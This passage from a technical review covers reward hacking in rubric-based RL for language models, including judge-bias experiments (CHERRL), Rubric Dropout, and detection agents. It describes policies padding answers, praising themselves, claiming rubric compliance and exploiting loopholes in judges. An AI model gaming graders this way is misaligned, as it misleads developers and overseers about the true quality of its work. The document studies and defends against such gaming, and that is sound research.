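On HealthBench-Hard, both judges' scores rose at first, but Sonnet's peaked near step 240 and then declined, while gpt-4o-mini's kept rising to 72 percent. On ResearchQA, Sonnet's score peaked near step 200 and then fell 21.5 points to about 46 percent by step 600. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with learned reward models. Both runs lasted at least two and a half times as long as Sonnet's score took to peak.

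Someone watching only the training reward would have seen nothing wrong, because gpt-4o-mini was giving the policy nearly the maximum score. Scores that high may also have led GRPO to amplify the judge's mistakes.

The early peaks, at step 240, came only about halfway through the first pass, so quality began to fall when the policy had not yet trained on about half of the rubrics. The policy must therefore have picked up habits that earned credit under many rubrics, rather than learning what each one left out. Yang and colleagues point to generic criteria such as "well-organized", which recur across prompts. A policy that learns to open every answer with a neat bulleted summary can earn that credit wherever such a criterion appears. As with OpenAI's shared propositions, the policy trains on these criteria far more than once per pass.

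### Why a fixed bias cannot explain it

Both judges make mistakes, so the gap between their scores proves little on its own. Suppose gpt-4o-mini always scored answers 30 points too high and Sonnet always scored them 2 points too low. The gap would be 32 points at every checkpoint, and the two curves would rise and fall together.

A constant rate of false credit would widen the gap slightly as quality fell, but the scores would still move in the same direction. If gpt-4o-mini always credited 60 percent of the criteria an answer failed, it would give 72 percent to an answer that met 30 percent of them. If quality then fell to 28 percent, the judge's score would fall to 71.2. For one curve to rise while the other falls, at least one judge's errors must change as the policy changes.

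Sonnet could be the source of the changing errors. If it became harsher on the kind of answer a late policy writes, the policy's score could fall while the true quality of its answers stayed level. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, so they examined individual criteria and the answers themselves.

At step 600, gpt-4o-mini credited 41.5 percent of all medical criteria while Sonnet rejected them, and the reverse happened for only 2.5 percent. In science the figures were 43.4 and 0.1 percent. This could mean that gpt-4o-mini, the training judge, was lenient or that Sonnet, the outside judge, was harsh. The answers are more persuasive evidence of leniency, because late in training they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. People could settle the matter by checking a sample of the disputed verdicts, but Yang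 and colleagues report no such check.

A different team found similar behaviour with the same training data. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained policies on RubricHub's science prompts for 600 steps with Qwen3-32B as the judge. One policy had first learned from answers written by a larger model that could read the rubric. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2 percent of this policy's responses for mentioning the rubric or vouching for their own correctness, structure or length. When the same judge regraded the flagged responses with an instruction not to give credit for such claims alone, the policy's average score dropped from 0.830 to 0.404.

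In one example, the task was to derive a formula in statistical physics. The policy wrote that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria, and the judge gave it full marks. Moonshot's rule against self-justification in Kimi K2 targets this behaviour.

However, 600 steps of rubric training don't always produce this trick. Wang and colleagues prepared a second policy by on-policy distillation, which DeepSeek also used for V4. The teacher was a larger model that could read the rubric. After the same rubric training, the search flagged only 1.7 percent of this policy's responses, and regrading barely changed its score, from 0.894 to 0.889. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first policy had copied claims of compliance from its teacher, which was instructed to maximize the rubric score. But when they removed that instruction in a separate run, the policy learned to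 write outlines of answers instead. Regrading tests for only one kind of false credit, so the second policy could have had other faults.

### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric Dropout changes the weighted average slightly. For each criterion j, a mask value mⱼ is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if it doesn't:

reward = (m₁w₁c₁ + … + mₖwₖcₖ) / (m₁w₁ + … + mₖwₖ)

At each step, the method randomly drops a fraction f of the criteria, usually 30 or 50 percent, but always keeps at least three. The judge still checks the full rubric in one call, so dropout requires no extra judging. Evaluation uses every criterion.

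All 16 responses to a prompt share the same mask. Otherwise a response could beat the others in its group simply because it drew easier criteria. Sharing the mask also makes the denominator irrelevant. If sᵢ is the numerator for response i and Z is the total weight of the kept criteria, the GRPO advantage is

(sᵢ/Z − mean/Z) / (standard deviation/Z) = (sᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation here are those of the group's numerators. Z is the same for every response, so it cancels, and developers can divide by the kept weight, the full weight or nothing without changing the result.

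In the blood-thinner example from the first section, Response B told the patient to stop the medicine. To show what a mask does, the table gives each response's advantage when the reward leaves out one of the four criteria.

| Criterion left out | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.27 | +0.22 | +0.04 | −1.53 |
| Warning about bleeding | +1.71 | −0.45 | −0.81 | −0.45 |
| Advice to ask a pharmacist | +0.84 | −0.08 | +0.84 | −1.61 |
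| Mention of paracetamol | +1.29 | −0.04 | +0.26 | −1.51 |
| Pitfall: telling the patient to stop | +0.63 | +1.31 | −0.97 | −0.97 |

Three of the masks turn response B's small advantage into a disadvantage. The fourth removes the only criterion that B fails, which makes B the best answer in the group. Averaged over the four masks, B's advantage is +0.19, close to the +0.22 it had under the full rubric. So random dropping doesn't correct a bad trade-off between criteria, and it sometimes removes the safety check. Yang and colleagues mention protecting essential criteria from dropout as a possible extension but did not test it.

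They attribute the benefit to noise. Dropout at rate f multiplies the average advantage by 1 − f, but GRPO removes that factor when it divides by the standard deviation. The advantage still varies between masks, with variance f(1 − f) times the sum of the criteria's squared contributions. Suppose one response leads its group by 1 point on a single criterion, and another leads by 0.1 points on each of ten. At 50 percent dropout, both lead by 0.5 on average, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 0.16 for the second. Noise slows learning, so dropout should slow the learning of tricks that depend on one criterion more than the learning of broad improvements.

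Yang and colleagues treat this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. Its clear weakness is that a response can fool the judge on many criteria at once, for instance by claiming to have met them all. Such a response looks the same as a broad improvement, so dropout would hardly affect its score. Noise also averages out over thousands of prompts, so a trick that works on a single generic criterion should still be reinforced, only more slowly.

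### Near-duplicate criteria

Many rubrics reward the same thing more than once. One medical question in RubricHub is about the age at which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Three of the question's 16 criteria reward saying that the condition becomes rare after about age five, and one of those three requires a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit".

If dropout removes each criterion independently with a probability of 50 percent, all three disappear together only 0.5³ = 12.5 percent of the time. (The actual method would drop exactly eight of the 16, which lowers the figure to 10 percent.) The rest of the time, at least one of them still rewards the same content. Block Dropout puts the three in one block and drops or keeps them together, so the shared requirement disappears 50 percent of the time.

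The researchers build the blocks before training, using a small language model to measure how similar criteria are in meaning. They link pairs whose similarity is above a fixed threshold and split any block that gets too large. Duplicate criteria seem to make ordinary dropout much less effective. In a check on saved responses to eight science prompts, dropping half of the criteria removed only about 20 percent of the variation in reward.

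### How much dropout helped

The table gives Sonnet's scores in percent. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Subject | Model | Full rubric, best | Full rubric, late | 30% dropout, late | 50% dropout, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine | 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine | 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science | 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
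| Science | 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science | 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Randomly dropping criteria raised the score late in training by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science, and barely changed the reward on training prompts. In science, all six runs with dropped criteria beat the matching run with full rubrics, so luck is an unlikely explanation. At 8 billion parameters, the gains were largest on criteria about substance, such as comparisons and limitations.

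The medical gains are much less certain. The 3-point figure comes from the 4-billion-parameter policy with 50 percent dropout, the only dropout setting in the table that Yang and colleagues ran twice. The single run without dropout averaged 23.2 percent. The first run with dropout averaged 26.2 percent, a gain of 3.0 points, but the second averaged 23.1 percent, slightly below the run without dropout. The two dropout runs had identical set-ups, yet they differ by 3.1 points, which is as large as any medical gain in the table.

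The best dropout rate is similarly uncertain. In medicine with the largest policy, rates from 20 to 50 percent raised the score by 0.4 to 2.0 points, and a rate of 60 percent lowered it by half a point. Yang and colleagues recommend 30 to 50 percent, but these results are too close to rank from single runs.

Block Dropout scored higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of subject and model size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point difference again comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, for which the researchers compared the later run of each method. Averaging both runs reduces the difference to about 0.9 points, and ordinary dropout scored higher in the earlier runs.

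The dropout policies also kept more variety in their output. Entropy measures how unpredictable a policy's next token is. For the largest science policy, it averaged 0.295 with full rubrics, 0.347 with ordinary dropout and 0.356 with Block Dropout from step 300 to step 600. This fits the idea that dropout slows the collapse into a single template. But noisier rewards could also keep entropy higher without making answers better, so the entropy difference is supporting evidence at most.

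Randomly dropping criteria did not make training stable. With 30 and 50 percent dropout, the largest science policies still fell 18.0 and 16.4 points from their peaks by step 600, compared with 21.5 on full rubrics. Yang and colleagues extended the full-rubric and 50 percent runs to two passes, or about 920 steps. The dropout policy stayed ahead, which suggests that dropout did not just delay the same collapse. Quality still did not return to its peak.

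### Giving more weight to informative criteria

*Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach with POW3R, a method that shifts weight towards criteria on which the responses in a group differ. A criterion that every response in the group meets, or that none meets, gives GRPO no training signal because it adds the same amount to every score. In tests with two untrained policies, roughly half of all criteria were of one of these two kinds.

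If a share p of the responses meets a criterion, the standard deviation of its verdicts is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when p is one half. POW3R divides this by the average for the criterion's category, turns the ratio into a factor between 0.67 and 1.5, and multiplies the criterion's weight by that factor. In a category with three equally weighted criteria, met by all of the responses, half of them and one in 16, the factors would settle at about 0.67, 1.5 and 0.98.

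When a policy uses a trick in half of its responses, scores on the criterion it exploits vary as much as possible, so POW3R raises that criterion's weight just as the trick is becoming more common. Yang and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation for the result of their medical test, in which POW3R peaked at nearly the same score as the ordinary reward (31.0 against 31.2 percent) but had a lower late average (27.0 against 28.2 percent).

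Tyagi and colleagues reported the reverse. On a hard subset of HealthBench, Qwen3-8B scored 31.5 percent when trained with their version and 29.9 percent with an ordinary weighted sum, averaged over three runs. Qwen3-4B scored 32.7 percent and 29.6 percent, respectively. Utkarsh Tyagi and Yunzhong He worked on both papers, so a hostile comparison is unlikely to explain the conflicting results.

The two tests differ in several ways that could matter. RubricHub has no category labels, so Yang and colleagues could not balance the categories, and they recalculated the factors at every step without the smoothing used in the original. Without categories, the cancellation behind Rubric Dropout applies here too. Lowering the weight of a criterion that every response meets has no effect once GRPO standardizes the scores, so the reweighting changes only the balance among criteria that some responses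 meet and others don't.

The original runs also put tighter limits on how far the policy could move, with a KL coefficient of 0.1 and a learning rate less than a third of the one in the *Rubric Dropout* runs. Their policies trained on other prompts from HealthBench itself. In a companion experiment with images, training with the ordinary rubric reward was still reaching new validation highs at step 581 of 664. The validation judge was a larger sibling of the training judge and used the same kind of rubric, so it might have missed a decline. Still, the contrast again shows that a step count means little without the KL coefficient, learning rate and training prompts.

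### Stopping at the peak

Dropout barely changes a policy's peak performance. Across the 12 dropout runs in the main comparison, the peak averages 0.9 points higher than in the matching full-rubric run, and most of the difference comes from science. The larger gains appear only after the peak, when a developer could already have stopped training.

In every row of the table, the best checkpoint of the full-rubric run scores higher than either dropout policy's late average. For the largest science policy, stopping near step 200 gives 67.5 percent, which is 10 points higher than the run with 50 percent dropout scores late in training. Choosing the best of 30 noisy measurements overstates the score somewhat, but not by 10 points. A developer can also combine the two methods by stopping a dropout run at its own peak.

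Stopping early requires an outside judge during training. Grading 1,000 prompts at 30 checkpoints takes 30,000 calls to Sonnet, about 5 percent of the number made to gpt-4o-mini in training, assuming 64 prompts per step. At 20 times the price, the checks would cost about as much as all the training rewards. Grading 200 prompts every 40 steps would cut that by 90 percent but make the curve noisier. If even this is too expensive, dropout is more attractive, because a developer who uses it loses less by stopping too late.

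A warning sign in the reward itself would be even easier to monitor. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the polarization of rewards over several rounds of training. For its largest policy, polarization rose from 0.054 in the second round to 0.195 in the third, above a threshold of 0.15, and performance collapsed in the fourth. Each round also trained a new rubric generator, so the same threshold might not work when the rubrics stay fixed.

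Any stopping rule also depends on what the outside judge measures. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which also used RubricHub's medical prompts, most of the decline in the score on the physicians' criteria came within the first 50 steps, so stopping at step 240 would be far too late. The paper's remedy, which gives credit only when a response meets a whole group of related criteria, slowed the decline, but the score still fell from 50.3 percent at step 50 to 35.3 percent by step 300.

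Sonnet graded answers only against the benchmarks' rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges without a rubric could prefer the starting model even when rubric scores held steady, so a reader comparing whole answers might have wanted to stop training before Sonnet's scores peaked.

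## Experiments with biases planted in the judge

In the *Rubric Dropout* runs, the policy had probably learned to exploit gpt-4o-mini, but nobody knew beforehand which flaws that judge had. It probably had several, so the runs can't show which one caused the decline or when. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found both naturally occurring judge errors and rubric gaps in the same runs, which makes the cause of a decline even harder to isolate.

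*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, published in June 2026 by Wang, Hao and colleagues at three Chinese universities, avoids this problem with CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), an environment that adds a known bias to the judge's score. The researchers can therefore track how much of the reward comes from that bias.

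### How CHERRL computes the reward

The policy was Qwen3-4B, which trained with GRPO on either HealthBench or VerInstruct, a set of instructions with checkable constraints. Two judges graded every response, and both used the model Qwen3.5-27B. One applied the rubric and gave a score from 0 to 1, here called the clean score. The other checked only for the planted feature:

biased reward = clean score + α × bonus

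The bonus is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 otherwise. In the main runs α was 0.5, so the feature was worth as much as half the rubric.

Wang, Hao and colleagues planted four biases in the judge. The lexical bias favoured particular words, such as "empower" on VerInstruct and a closing "feel free" on HealthBench. The tone bias favoured polite or reassuring endings, the self-praise bias favoured claims that the response was good, and the format bias favoured a three-part structure.

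The clean score may still contain Qwen3.5-27B's own biases. Two of the researchers graded responses from 24 evaluation steps with the same rubrics, and their scores differed from the clean score by 0.095 on average. This agreement supports the judge's accuracy, but it can't show anything the rubrics leave out. The clean judge also supplies part of the reward, so the only outside evidence comes from benchmarks run after training.

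### How the researchers date the onset

CHERRL dates the onset of hacking from two signals. The first is the average gap between the biased reward and the clean score. With α at 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means 20 percent of responses earned the bonus. The second is the share of high-scoring responses in which a text search finds the planted feature.

The onset is the first step at which both signals, smoothed over five steps, exceed their thresholds. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, the researchers tried 12 combinations of thresholds, with gaps of 0.08 to 0.12 and shares of 15 to 30 percent. They report the most common onset and the full range.

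Their formal definition of reward hacking also requires true quality to stop rising, but the onset rule only marks when the feature spreads. Quality could start to fall earlier or later. The feature can also appear before the onset. When the researchers read samples without knowing the training step, they found at least weak signs of it in 90 to 100 percent of high-scoring responses from before the onset in four of the six hacked runs.

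### How "feel free" became a habit

The lexical bias on HealthBench shows how a stray phrase can take over. Suppose the policy writes four answers to a health question, and one happens to end with "feel free to ask". With invented clean scores, the bonus changes the GRPO advantages as follows:

| Answer | Clean score | Advantage without bonus | Biased reward | Advantage with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
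| A | 0.60 | +1.07 | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| B | 0.55 | +0.53 | 0.55 | −0.32 |
| C, with "feel free to ask" | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | +1.59 |
| D | 0.35 | −1.60 | 0.35 | −1.17 |

Answer C is only average, but it is now the only one the update makes more likely. The update makes even the best answer less likely.

In the actual run, the onset came at step 91. The phrase appeared in 20 percent of answers at step 93, 40 percent at step 103 and 60 percent at step 111. Its odds grew sixfold in those 18 steps, or about 10 percent per step. Once every answer in a group has the phrase, only the clean score separates them, which may be why this bias did relatively little damage.

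The size of the bonus mattered less than one might expect. The phrase reached 20 percent prevalence at step 139 with α at 0.3, and at step 80 with α at 1.0. In the invented group, answer C's advantage would rise only from +1.41 to +1.69 between those two values, because GRPO divides a larger bonus by a larger standard deviation. For the format bias on VerInstruct, prevalence reached 20 percent between steps 169 and 171 at all three values of α. A small flaw in a judge could therefore be almost as harmful as a large one if it outweighs the ordinary differences between responses.

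### Onset and damage

The policy exploited the planted bias in six of the eight combinations of bias and dataset. The last column compares its final benchmark score with that of a policy trained without a planted bias. The benchmark is IFBench, a test of instruction following, for the VerInstruct dataset and HealthBench itself for the HealthBench dataset.

| Dataset | Bias | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio | Difference in points |
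|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | −6.0 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | −6.0 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | −9.6 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | None | | |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | −4.2 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | −3.0 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | −11.3 |
| HealthBench | Format | None | | |

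Self-praise was the last bias to lead to hacking, and it did the most damage. If both self-praise runs had stopped at step 400, the onset rule would have detected no hacking in either, even though the judge had the bias from the start.

The comparison of damage is less certain, because the paper doesn't report total run lengths and the policies may have spent very different amounts of time exploiting their biases. On VerInstruct, the lexical run had its last checkpoint at step 631, more than 500 steps after the onset, and the self-praise run reached at least step 492. Some policies also finished above the untrained model. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 percent, the policy with the lexical bias 44.4 percent, and the policy without a planted bias 47.4 percent, so the bias cancelled only some of the benefit of training.

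A general benchmark might not have revealed the damage. On Arena-Hard, the VerInstruct policy with the self-praise bias scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy without a planted bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the learned habits also misled the benchmark's judge.

### Discoverability and exploitability

Wang, Hao and colleagues use "discoverability" for how soon the policy finds a bias. They explain it with the odds ratio, which compares how common the feature the bias rewards is in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A response is successful if its clean score is above 0.5. If 20 percent of successful responses and 25 percent of unsuccessful ones have the feature, the odds are 0.25 and 0.33, and the ratio is 0.75. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful responses, so the policy has to give up some clean score to pursue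 it.

Biases with lower ratios generally had later onsets, but this pattern rests on six runs and depends on the window used to calculate the ratio. Over the first 30 steps, the ratio was 1.01 for the format bias on VerInstruct and 0.78 for the lexical bias on HealthBench, yet the format bias's onset came 210 steps after the lexical bias's. The ratio also doesn't account for how common the feature is. A phrase that appears once in 10,000 responses will rarely earn a bonus, however good those responses are. The paper suggests that the policy never learned to exploit two of the biases because the features they rewarded were rare.

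"Exploitability" is how quickly the behaviour and its reward grow after the onset. Every bonus was worth the same, so Wang, Hao and colleagues looked at how easily the policy could produce each feature. When they asked Qwen3-4B for each one directly, it succeeded in 100 percent of attempts for the lexical bias, 98.7 percent for tone, 95 percent for self-praise and 66 percent for format. The format bias also spread much more slowly than the others, taking about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 percent in smoothed prevalence. This fits their explanation that features spread faster when the policy can produce them easily, but a single slow case can't establish it.

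### Finding the onset in training logs

Developers of real models have no planted bonus to track, so Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that looks for hacking in ordinary training logs. Their Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA) receives the prompts, responses, rubrics and total rewards, but not the clean scores or bonuses. It can read samples, count phrases and run its own code. In its successful runs, it compared early and late responses, identified a suspicious habit, and searched for the training steps when it became common.

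The table compares RHDA with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and with a simpler monitor that reads the policy's reasoning at 16 fixed steps. Each detector's errors are averages over the runs in which it raised an alert.

| Detector | Steps from main onset | Steps outside onset range | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 20 | 2 | 0 of 6 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 28 | 3 | 0 of 6 |
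| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 33 | 13 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 45 | 14 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 46 | 37 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 | 70 | 55 | 0 of 6 |
| Reasoning monitor | 72 | 57 | 3 of 6 |

RHDA was more accurate than Claude Code with the same Qwen3.5-plus model, so its search procedure seems to help. However, all six runs contained hacking, so the test can't measure false alarms on runs without it. The two settings in which the policy never exploited the bias would have been an obvious first choice for measuring them.

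The closest evidence on false alarms comes from alerts that were too early. Because responses were getting longer, Claude Code with Haiku dated hacking in the HealthBench self-praise run to step 158, about 300 steps before the onset. This counts as an error in the scoring, but the policy may have been exploiting a natural preference for length in the clean judge.

RHDA sometimes identified when hacking began but misidentified its cause. With Qwen3.5-397B, it dated the start of self-praise on HealthBench to within one step but attributed the hacking to a formatting template. A developer who relied on that explanation might fix the wrong flaw.

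The agent also had access to responses from long after the hacking began. When the researchers severely limited its tool calls, it placed the onset near the end of several runs, because it had found the habit only once it was obvious. These results show that an agent can reconstruct when hacking began, but not that it can detect hacking early enough to prevent the damage.

### From planted biases to real judges

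CHERRL shows that a single flaw in a judge can cause hacking, even when the rest of the reward still favours good responses. It can't show how common such flaws are in deployed judges or how easily a policy would find them. The researchers chose the features and built the second judge to reward them every time. A real judge may reward such a feature only occasionally, or only on certain prompts.

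Real judges have flaws. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) sorts 12 types of judge bias into four categories, but a list of biases doesn't show which ones a policy will exploit. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that policies trained with reinforcement learning easily exploit general-purpose models used as mathematics judges, even without a planted bias. These policies earned credit for ordinary wrong solutions, so a search for a telltale phrase might have found nothing.

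Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, left the judges as they were and planted tricks in the policy. They took 14 kinds of empty answer that some judges accept, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:", and mixed them into the examples used to fine-tune a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model then trained for 300 steps on mathematics problems, and its only reward came from a judge that compared its answers with the known solutions. For each trick, the researchers had already calculated its exposure:

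exposure = responses per step × share that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the trick with the highest exposure. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. How dangerous a flaw is therefore depends on the policy as well as the judge, which fits CHERRL's two failed attempts. The judges in this study didn't use rubrics, so the exact relationship may not carry over to judges that do.

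Without planted tricks, Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation in 300 steps, but their figures suggest that this is weak evidence about longer training. Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses used any of the tricks, which gives at most 0.03 rewarded tricks per step. In the runs with exploitation, a trick was rewarded at least 234 times before it became established. At the original model's rate, that would take more than 8,000 steps, although the rate would rise as training reinforced the trick. Sampling 100 times as many responses per step could reach 234 rewards in about 80 steps.

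Blocking one trick may not protect a run for long. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that blocked the first trick the policy had exploited, the policy began exploiting another only 10 or 20 steps later than in the original runs. In three of four runs with two planted tricks, the policy first exploited the one that the judge accepted less often but had switched to the other by step 300.

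## Training runs in which the rubrics were changed along the way

If blocking one trick gains as little time as it did for Lyu and colleagues, a single repair won't be enough. Other researchers keep changing the criteria as the policy changes, much as Moonshot kept updating Kimi K2's critic, hoping to train for longer than a fixed rubric allows.

### Defences added between stages

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, with more than 10,000 rubrics but only about 5,000 training examples. They split the training into stages because training on some kinds of rubric made the model worse at tasks covered by others. A model trained only on creativity and empathy lost about 6 points on each of two tests of following precise instructions, Collie and IFEval. The first stage therefore taught instruction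 following, using code checks and fixed rubrics, and the second added creative and social tasks.

In the early runs, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers collected responses with unusually high rewards, sorted them by how they exploited the criteria, and wrote a defence rubric, which they applied in every later stage. Under this rubric, a response scores zero, whatever its other merits, if it praises the user's question in its first sentence or praises itself, for example in a closing note about how complete and objective it is.

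In an ordinary weighted sum, self-praise that fails one criterion can still raise the total reward by fooling the judge on two others. A veto prevents this by setting the whole reward to zero.

Moonshot banned the same two habits in Kimi K2, and self-praise was the most damaging of the biases planted in CHERRL. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes similar behaviour in RIFL, a 2025 method for training models to follow instructions. The RIFL models produced stray artifacts and long self-evaluations that fooled the judge, and He and colleagues added criteria against both. Since several teams have independently encountered self-praise, developers have good reason to penalize it from the first step.

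Huang and colleagues report that their defence rubric prevented sudden jumps in reward and let them train for longer. They give no step counts, quality curve or matching run without the defence, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The finished model averaged 70.5 on seven mostly open-ended benchmarks, up from 65.3. It also gained 4.2 points on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems but lost 4.3 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and 2.7 on GPQA-Diamond. Code checks in the first stage were one safeguard, but they evidently didn't protect every skill.

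### A criterion gamed and revised

Huang and colleagues repaired their rubrics between stages. *AMARIS* (2026) describes a system in which a language model revises the rubrics during training and keeps a record of lessons. One sample lesson in its instructions is that a criterion for wit tends to encourage sarcasm and needs tightening.

Suppose a policy writes speeches for a colleague's retirement, and the rubric has three equally weighted criteria: the speech mentions an achievement, thanks the colleague and is witty. All four speeches below mention an achievement, and all but the last thank the colleague. The judge gives credit for wit to the two sarcastic speeches and misses a gentle joke in the first. The revised criterion requires a joke the colleague would enjoy, without mockery. (The speeches and verdicts are invented.)

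| Speech | Reward, old rubric | Advantage | Reward, revised rubric | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle joke about the colleague's coffee | 0.67 | −0.58 | 1.00 | +1.41 |
| Sincere, no joke | 0.67 | −0.58 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Sarcasm about old mistakes, with thanks | 1.00 | +1.73 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Sarcasm about old mistakes, no thanks | 0.67 | −0.58 | 0.33 | −1.41 |

Revising the rubric changes the update from making only a sarcastic speech more likely to favouring the gentle joke. But the policy could next learn to open every speech with the same harmless pun, which would satisfy the new wording. Someone would then have to notice the pun and revise the criterion again.

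The average reward also fell from 0.75 to 0.67, although the speeches were the same. If it rises to 0.80 over the next hundred steps, we can't tell from that number alone whether the speeches are better than they were before the revision.

### Criteria written from the policy's own responses

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei and colleagues look for new criteria during training by comparing pairs of responses, which can reveal errors or strengths that the existing rubric doesn't mention. Policies trained this way scored up to 8 points higher across AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and GPQA than policies trained only on human-written rubrics. GPQA has an answer key, so its scores are the hardest of the three to raise with a pleasing style. The gain is evidence that the added criteria were useful, but it doesn't show how long either kind of policy could have kept improving.

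Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, apply a similar idea to much longer training. DR Tulu is an 8-billion-parameter model, built on Qwen3-8B, that searches the web and scientific papers and writes reports with citations. Its rubrics change as follows:

1. Before training, a search program collects documents about each question. GPT-4.1 reads them and writes initial criteria, which stay in the rubric throughout.
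2. At each training step, the policy writes several reports on a question. GPT-4.1 reads the reports alongside the existing criteria and proposes up to five more, some for strengths and some for faults.
3. GPT-4.1-mini grades every report on every criterion with 0, 0.5 or 1, and the policy trains on the weighted result.
4. The system deletes any added criterion on which all the reports scored the same. Of the rest, it keeps a limited number with the widest spread of scores.

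The new criteria apply immediately to the same reports that prompted them. Shao and colleagues give the example of a policy that copies passages word for word from its sources to score well on citations. A new criterion can penalize this copying.

Another test of evolving criteria used a single request, for a survey of a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The only initial criterion was that the survey should mention the first paper on the technique. Some responses contained Python code, which this criterion did not penalize. With evolving criteria, the system began to penalize the code, and it became less common than in a run with the initial criterion alone. The test was small, but it directly shows that changing a rubric during training can address a fault the first version missed.

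Once no report contains Python code, every report passes the criterion against it, so the deletion rule removes that criterion. If the code comes back, GPT-4.1 has to detect it again. The rule also favours criteria on which the reports differ most, so, like POW3R, it can favour a criterion while a trick that exploits it is spreading.

### DR Tulu beyond 1,000 steps

DR Tulu's training is the best evidence against pessimism about long rubric training. Shao and colleagues plot the average score on three outside benchmarks for up to 4,000 steps, more than six times the length of the main *Rubric Dropout* runs. The table gives scores before reinforcement learning, at step 1,000 of the main run, and for the final model.

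| Benchmark | Before | Step 1,000 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA (scientific literature) | 72.3 | 85.8 | 88.3 |
| HealthBench | 38.1 | 42.2 | 52.8 |
| ResearchQA | 68.5 | 70.2 | 75.7 |
| DeepResearchBench (general research) | 39.0 | 40.1 | 45.4 |
| Average | 54.5 | 59.6 | 65.6 |

(The paper gives the first average as 53.9, but the four scores average 54.5.)

More than half of the total gain came after step 1,000. By that step, the policy had made most of its progress on ScholarQA but had barely improved on DeepResearchBench. Shao and colleagues note that some scores looked flat early on and rose with more training. A developer who stopped at the first plateau would have missed most of the improvement on three of the four benchmarks. *Rubric Dropout* warns against the opposite mistake, training for too long.

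DR Tulu's policy trained on about 9,000 questions. At eight questions per step, 4,000 steps would be about three and a half passes over them, and at 32 per step, about 14. The *Rubric Dropout* policies peaked halfway through their first pass, so DR Tulu probably improved for longer in passes as well as in steps.

However, the evolving criteria seem to explain only a small part of this. In a separate comparison over 2,500 steps, Shao and colleagues trained one policy with evolving rubrics and another with only the initial criteria. The fixed-rubric policy was at most about 2 points behind, although the gap widened during training. A fixed rubric therefore remained usable for 2,500 steps, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fixed rubrics always fail within a few hundred.

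The way the initial criteria were written may have helped. Shao and colleagues found that 56 percent of the criteria based on search results stated a specific fact, compared with 22 percent of those a model wrote from memory. A criterion that says which benchmarks to discuss and why is harder to game than "discusses benchmarks," which a policy can satisfy by naming one. In an earlier test, 500 steps of training with search-based criteria raised the average score on four benchmarks from 54.7 to 56.7. Training with a single general rubric for every question left the average at 54.8 and lowered three of the four scores.

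Several other parts of the training also constrained the policy. It began reinforcement learning after supervised training on 16,000 examples, most of them written by GPT-5. Its reward included small bonuses for using the search tools and for following the required format. For the first 650 steps of the main run, it also earned a reward when the passages it cited supported its claims. When Shao and colleagues split a run in two and switched off the citation reward in one branch, the two branches had similar results, so that reward probably wasn't essential after the start.

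All four outside benchmarks grade long answers against rubrics that people wrote or checked. They don't use the training judge, so a trick that worked only on GPT-4.1-mini should not have raised the scores. But because the training also used rubrics, a general habit of covering more points would raise both the reward and the benchmark scores, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges without a rubric could rate the result poorly. Short questions with known answers provide a partial check. DR Tulu's average on three such tests rose from 58.0 percent before reinforcement learning to 61.3 at step 1,000, although it had trained only on long reports. That rules out a broad loss of accuracy over those steps, but not padding in the reports.

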